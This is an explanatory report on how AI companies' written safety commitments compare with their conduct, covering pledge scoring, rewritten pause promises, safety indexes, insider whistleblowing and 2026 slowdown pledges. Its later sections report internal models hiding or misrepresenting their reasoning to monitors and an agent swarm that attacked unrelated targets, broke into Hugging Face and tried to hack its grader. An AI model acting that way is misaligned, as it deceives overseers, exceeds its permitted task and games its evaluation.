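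Inspections would create risks even if nobody cheated. Foreign inspectors could steal a company's methods or models, and a government could use the same powers to spy on its own citizens. Baker and colleagues suggest tools that check a claim without revealing secrets, but many of these do not exist yet. The inspections that countries could begin soonest are also the most intrusive, because they require people to enter the buildings. Neither government is likely to accept that unless it fears uncontrolled AI more than losing secrets to the other.

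## AI companies' written safety commitments compared with their conduct

Since 2023, AI companies have put many safety promises in writing. Outsiders can check whether a company has published evidence of keeping a promise and whether it has since rewritten the promise. But nobody has the kind of access to these companies that treaty inspectors have to a government's factories, where they can compare what the government promised with what they find.

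### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models as a hostile user might, to find dangers before release (known as red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
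- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise sound and pictures made by AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set no penalties and did not define what would count as success. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company behind its rivals had committed to little. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

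In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, with no exception for cases in which a rival went ahead. By June 2026, at least two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no public framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside review of nine companies.

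### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards people for finding flaws in its AI systems. They looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

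The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, and Apple came last with four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and pictures | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
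| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, and most of those companies passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. The bottom score is uncertain because the paper's summary gives a different figure, 17%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the detailed results and none in the introduction.

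Companies did best at keeping promises that required little of them or helped sell their products. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also advertises their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the American government, and only those two had tested for every danger listed in the commitments.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This looks better than the early record of Responsible Care, whose members reduced pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. But the forum's members are also the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, so membership may not have caused the difference.

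These scores are an imperfect measure of compliance. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without any public evidence of it. Secrecy is also sensible in some cases, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. A company that scored zero for security may still be guarding its weights well.

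The method could also give too much credit. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A score also cannot show that a company acted because of its promise, since it might have done the same anyway. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did and what they changed.

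### How a safety framework works

The Seoul commitments left each company to design its own safety framework. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, told Fortune (2026) that the companies "kind of write their own rules." The frameworks nevertheless have a similar structure:

1. The company chooses which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.
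2. It works out how a model could contribute to a disaster and sets a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give people with a basic technical education significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons.
3. It tests whether the model has reached the threshold. Testers often use a version that does not refuse requests, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold to allow time to prepare.
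4. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft.
5. Staff check whether the safeguards work, and senior people decide what to do. At OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can overrule it.
6. If the safeguards are inadequate, the company delays the release or, for the most dangerous abilities, stops development.

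Companies have a lot of discretion in applying their safety thresholds. Most thresholds are described in words, so two honest testers could disagree about whether a model's help is "significant". The companies also differ in how much harm they are trying to prevent. OpenAI calls harm severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI uses figures of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind gives no number. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which left the thresholds with little practical effect.

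The last step is where a framework calls for voluntary restraint, and it is also where the largest companies have loosened their promises most.

### How the companies rewrote their promises to stop

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready for a model's next level of ability. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

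Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
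| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past pandemics | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded attackers, who should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or misuse stolen weights |
| Do the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Show the same for teams backed by the most powerful states, and for the company's own staff |

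Anthropic expects to meet its industry standard in the first case. For more dangerous models, it promises much less than it says safety would require.

Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more emphasis on the benefits and shortcomings it had found in over two years of using the policy.

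The new version also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it aims to have independent experts review these reports. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and say whether it meets them. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In the April 2025 version, it made its promise conditional on its rivals, saying it "may adjust" its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announced the change, and its safeguards remained stronger than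 the other developer's.

The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm once people can get it elsewhere. This is true of some dangers, but the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If a rival's safeguards rated two out of ten and OpenAI's rated eight, OpenAI could drop to three and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The 2025 framework still requires OpenAI to stop development if a model reaches the highest level of danger without adequate safeguards.

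In May 2024 Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without those safeguards. In February 2025 it called the safety of frontier AI a "global public good" and wrote that its adoption of its safety framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures, saying that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. The April 2026 version of the framework covers more dangers, including manipulation, and more of the company's internal use of its models.

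### The July 2026 review

The most prominent outside review of these changes came out in July 2026. It was the summer edition of a safety index that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has published roughly twice a year. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey of 35 questions, which five answered. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

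The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous summer. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
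| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the institute scored all four companies higher than a year earlier. This may be partly because it changed its indicators and added a reviewer. The overall score also averages six areas, so a company can raise its score by publishing more documents and running more tests, even while giving up its promise to pause.

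The review also found that no company had run controlled trials to test whether its flagship model helped people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some outside testers were paid by the company whose model they were testing. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use of the model inside the company. A company can therefore keep a promise to test before public release and still expose itself to a dangerous model for weeks.

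Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly. It said that its customers can add their own safety controls and that open models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on the previous edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automatic response.

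The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' opinions, especially since the institute could not verify what the companies told it. The finding about weakened promises depends much less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. In these replies, no one disputes that finding.

### Learning from experience or giving way to pressure

The companies may have revised their commitments because they were learning. In 2023 nobody had run a safety framework, and Anthropic now says it cannot specify far in advance which tests and safeguards future models will need. Dropping a promise it no longer expects to keep is more honest than leaving it in place. The race models, such as Gan's, also support Anthropic's argument about rivals, since in them one company's slowdown protects the world much less than a common rule does. The companies also tightened some parts of their frameworks; Meta,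 for example, added loss of control to the dangers it covers.

The changes can also be read as an erosion of the companies' commitments. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and the companies withdrew or weakened theirs as that time approached. They also added duties to report and study risks while loosening the duty to stop, which could cost them most. If they had only been correcting mistakes, at least one of the four would probably have strengthened its promise to pause. But all four face the same competitors, so they could have honestly reached the same conclusion.

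Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including in response to rivals, so it could remove its promise to pause without violating its own rules. But many people had taken the promise as binding. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

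AI companies' conduct has been more mixed than their written commitments. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and released a version with more safeguards to the public only in June. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, though a separate document it wrote to comply with the law did. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. These decisions show that a company can hold back even when this hurts its business. However, when interviewers asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made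 the final decision. A company may be unable to check for itself whether customers respect its limits.

The evidence so far suggests that competition has eroded at least the promises to pause. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic itself names competition as a reason for changing its promise. This doesn't imply bad faith, since Anthropic's leaders may have meant the original promise and then found the pressure greater than they expected, or motivated reasoning may have made pausing alone seem more pointless to them than it is.

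Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- Internal records could show whether a company began rewriting its promise before or after its tests suggested that a model was close to a threshold.
- A company that had really learned from experience should sometimes make a costly promise stricter, for example when a danger turns out to be worse than it thought.
- A company that gave way only because of its rivals should support laws that bind all of them, and restore its promise once such laws exist. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's positions on legislation did not match their safety commitments.
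- Anthropic's published goals will provide a simpler test. If it misses them and responds by setting easier ones, experience will be a poor explanation.

### Promises that the law now enforces

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged companies' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Lawmakers still used the voluntary frameworks as a model, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

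California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes materially false statements about following it, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois contain similar requirements.

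Safety frameworks are therefore no longer wholly voluntary in California, but companies still choose most of what goes into them. They have a reason to keep the frameworks vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. They can also keep the legally required document separate from their broader promises. Anthropic, for example, wrote a compliance framework for the harms the law defines, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still calls voluntary, covers more extreme dangers such as threats to human existence.

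European officials have more control than California's over what companies put in their safety frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general AI models agree to set measurable limits on acceptable risk and always to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties, which are backed by fines, apply whether or not a company signs. In California, a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

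## What people inside AI companies and laboratories report

Outsiders can see that a company has rewritten a promise, but usually only insiders know why. Their reports are hard to interpret because they choose whether to speak and often have something to lose. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in science, where they have surveyed thousands of people about misconduct.

### Surveys of scientists about misconduct

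In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009), Daniele Fanelli combined the results of 18 surveys. On average, about 2% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. About 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data.

The 2% is probably a lower bound. Scientists who have committed fraud have good reason to deny it or ignore the survey, and hardly anyone would confess to a fraud they did not commit. Fewer scientists admitted to misconduct when the questions used the words "fabrication" or "falsification".

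The 14% is the share of scientists who reported knowing of a case of fraud. The share who commit fraud could be lower, because each scientist knows many others and several may be reporting the same person. If every scientist knew the work of seven or eight colleagues well enough to notice fraud, a true rate of 2% would be enough for 14% to know of a case. If most fraud goes unnoticed even by close colleagues, the true rate could be much higher than 2%. Some respondents may also have repeated rumours, or judged colleagues more harshly than themselves.

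Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to get more truthful answers in a 2012 survey of over 2,000 American psychologists about questionable research practices. They promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and told some respondents that honest answers would increase the donation. These respondents reported their own conduct and guessed how many others had done the same. A scoring rule rewarded answers that were more common than the group had predicted. People tend to treat their own conduct as a clue to what others do, so in theory each person expects to score best by telling the truth.

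| Practice | Admitted without the reward for honesty | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything they had measured | 63% | 67% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 46% | 50% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38% | 43% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27% | 35% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The reward made little difference to admissions of practices that many psychologists considered defensible, but it almost tripled admissions of falsifying data. John and her colleagues also estimated that the true share of falsifiers was about 9%. This estimate is much less certain, because it relies partly on respondents' guesses about how many of their colleagues had falsified data and how many of those would admit it. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that the survey asked whether people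 had ever done these things, not how often.

The number of people who admit to misconduct therefore depends partly on how safe and worthwhile it is to admit it. For the same reason, a company that receives few complaints from its staff may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to complain.

### OpenAI's board and its exit agreements

Most inside evidence about AI companies comes from people who decided to speak, or from disputes that became public. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned five days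 after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four and then the company's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But he had also signed the employees' letter. A law firm hired by the new board found that trust had broken down, that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

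The employees' letter is ambiguous evidence too. Many signers probably admired Altman or thought the board had acted rashly, since it had barely explained itself. But employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal in doubt. Signing was not secret, so anyone who refused would have stood out.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, but Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and it released former employees from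 the promise.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at OpenAI, had refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told senators that he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. Before the agreements became public, an outsider might have assumed that other former employees were silent because they had no complaints.

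Less than three weeks after Piper's report, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements with employees to suppress warnings about risk, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous.

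### A resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought companies were developing AI irresponsibly, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (Mills, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

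Coxon gave up a lot of money to leave, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic's technology. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning about the whole industry could reduce the value of that too. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he said, though it is weaker evidence that the warning was correct.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. But he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought the company sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped it justify pushing ahead. American leaders made a similar mistake when they raced against an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles.

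Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is in one respect stronger evidence than the resignation, because he was making an awkward admission about a company where he still worked.

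Coxon and other former insiders testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). They may have been evading the question, but they may also have been honest, since forecasters who have spent months on it still disagree widely.

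### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Four days before that hearing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

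OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

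The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that he had tried to follow the company's policies while it was still working them out. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' reasoning readable so people could monitor it. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers informed.

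All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's newest model to the press. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly examined the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. People use that setting to hide wrongdoing, but also for ordinary privacy, and it may have erased the best evidence of who was right.

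The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a rule while sincerely trying to make AI safer, and a company has legitimate reasons to protect secrets, including model weaknesses that attackers could exploit. But OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have fired people working on something else for the same conduct. Korbak and colleagues feared that the dismissals would make other employees afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI was justified, because employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid outside experts altogether.

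An earlier episode is more informative about how OpenAI's leaders respond to warnings. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the firings. Citing the New York Times, they said two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. If the report is accurate, the employees identified a specific weakness before it mattered, and the executives overrode them because of competitive pressure or impatience.

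### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

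OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, citing a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. In the replies as Mills quoted them, neither company disputed that employees had these doubts.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few compared with the thousands of people who work at the two companies, so their accounts cannot show how common the doubts are. Readers also cannot check whether the sources had seen the test results themselves. OpenAI had already confirmed part of the account, that its models broke into Hugging Face.

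Employees have also expressed concern under their own names. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so signing was probably safe. The signatures show that worry about the race is widespread and respectable inside the companies, but not how many employees would support their own employer stopping first.

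### Shares and ownership

Most employees of frontier AI companies receive part of their pay in equity. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. An employee with most of her savings in one company has a strong reason to hope that its next model is safe enough to release, and this can bias her judgment even if she is honest. She also has a financial reason not to resign before her shares vest.

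A stock market listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares and gives outside investors more influence. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic has since gone public. A listing may also encourage honesty, because American securities law penalises public companies that mislead investors about important risks.

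Both companies have tried to design ownership structures that resist pressure from investors. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a commercial company that limited investors' returns. It removed that limit when it restructured in October 2025, which left the non-profit with about 26% of the commercial company and the right to appoint its directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) that a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. The vote ends after the holding company has had fewer than three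 founders for 90 days.

This structure makes it hard for public shareholders to force Anthropic to release a model. It offers less protection against the founders' misjudgement, since they have strong beliefs about the race and would still hold valuable shares after giving most away. The trust is the main check on the founders, because the directors it elects could replace the chief executive.

The trust might not be able to use that power in a crisis. Its role has no end date, but the rules behind it can be amended. OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within five days because employees and investors would not accept the decision. Trustees who wanted to stop a profitable release might face the same resistance from staff whose savings depended on it. They would be more likely to succeed if they could explain their reasons and many employees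 already shared their concerns.

### How far to believe insiders

People who resign in protest are not typical employees. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless. If 20 of them resign and speak out, and nine of the other 900 publicly defend the company, more than two-thirds of the people outsiders hear from will be critics, although 90% of employees disagree with them. If exit agreements silence those 20, outsiders will hear only praise, even though opinion inside the company is the same.

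People who stay at AI companies are no more representative than those who leave. Some keep quiet to protect their jobs, and others come to believe things that make their work easier to justify. But staff may also have been persuaded by good arguments or evidence outsiders have not seen, and many joined because they already thought careful people should be building AI. When critics leave, the remaining staff will seem more united even if nobody has changed their mind.

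Critics of the companies also suspect the opposite bias. Berkowitz quotes David Sacks, a former Trump official, who said that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, their calls for restraint would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competition. This suspicion is more plausible about executives who keep their shares than about employees who give theirs up.

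Insiders are most useful when they report something that others can check. Piper's sources had documents, and OpenAI changed its exit terms within days. The warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in should have left records that an investigator could obtain. Others can't check a prediction that AI will probably kill everyone in the same way. People who work at AI companies learn early what the models can do, but they have no record of successful predictions about extinction.

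### Protecting people who speak

California's SB 53 addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 open letter. It bars large frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even when the company has broken no law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and the company must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists as protected recipients, so it might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers.

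Legal protection may not be enough to get people to speak up. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 17%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seemed to help. In healthcare, where the American government often pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

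A similar reward would be harder to design for AI safety. Even 30% of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, which may be less than an employee's shares are worth. Regulators would have to pay rewards from another source or impose much larger fines.

Whistleblowing also tends to come late, after someone has given up on persuading the company from within. Open dissent can correct a mistake earlier and with less harm to everyone, if the people in charge are willing to act on it. It also helps outside evaluators embedded in the company, who may not know where to look unless employees feel free to tell them.

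Both safeguards rely on having enough people who understand what the company is doing. Kokotajlo warned senators that if companies automate AI research, their human staff will become like a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AIs, and will depend on explanations the AIs generate. Fewer people would then be able to notice that something was wrong, and a company could keep a secret by keeping a handful of them quiet.

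## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow AI development. Leading figures at three rival companies agreed with him the same day. Over the next eleven weeks, they were all able to act on their statements but not legally required to, so the period is a useful test of voluntary restraint.

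### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

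He gives two reasons for urgency. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Todd's scoring of company leaders' forecasts suggests that such a prediction should be taken seriously but may take longer to come true.

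Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He does not propose to halt training. His plan has three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Anthropic had started; OpenAI had said it would follow |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Companies in democracies, with government help | An American accord on controls and audits |
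| Agreements with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and China | An American-Chinese hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, while an invited evaluator depends on the company for access.

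Inviting evaluators in carries risks, because they can find embarrassing problems or leak secrets. But it takes a company little time, and time matters most in a race. The steps that would slow Anthropic down considerably were the ones Amodei said needed cooperation from rivals and governments.

He wants government support for the second step because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. For the third, he ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that each country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles without removing either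 side's deterrent. Until China agrees, he wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over it.

### Endorsements and a dare

Berkowitz recorded how quickly the others responded. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later, Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

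None of these messages named a speed, a date or a product that the company would give up. They came about seven weeks before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

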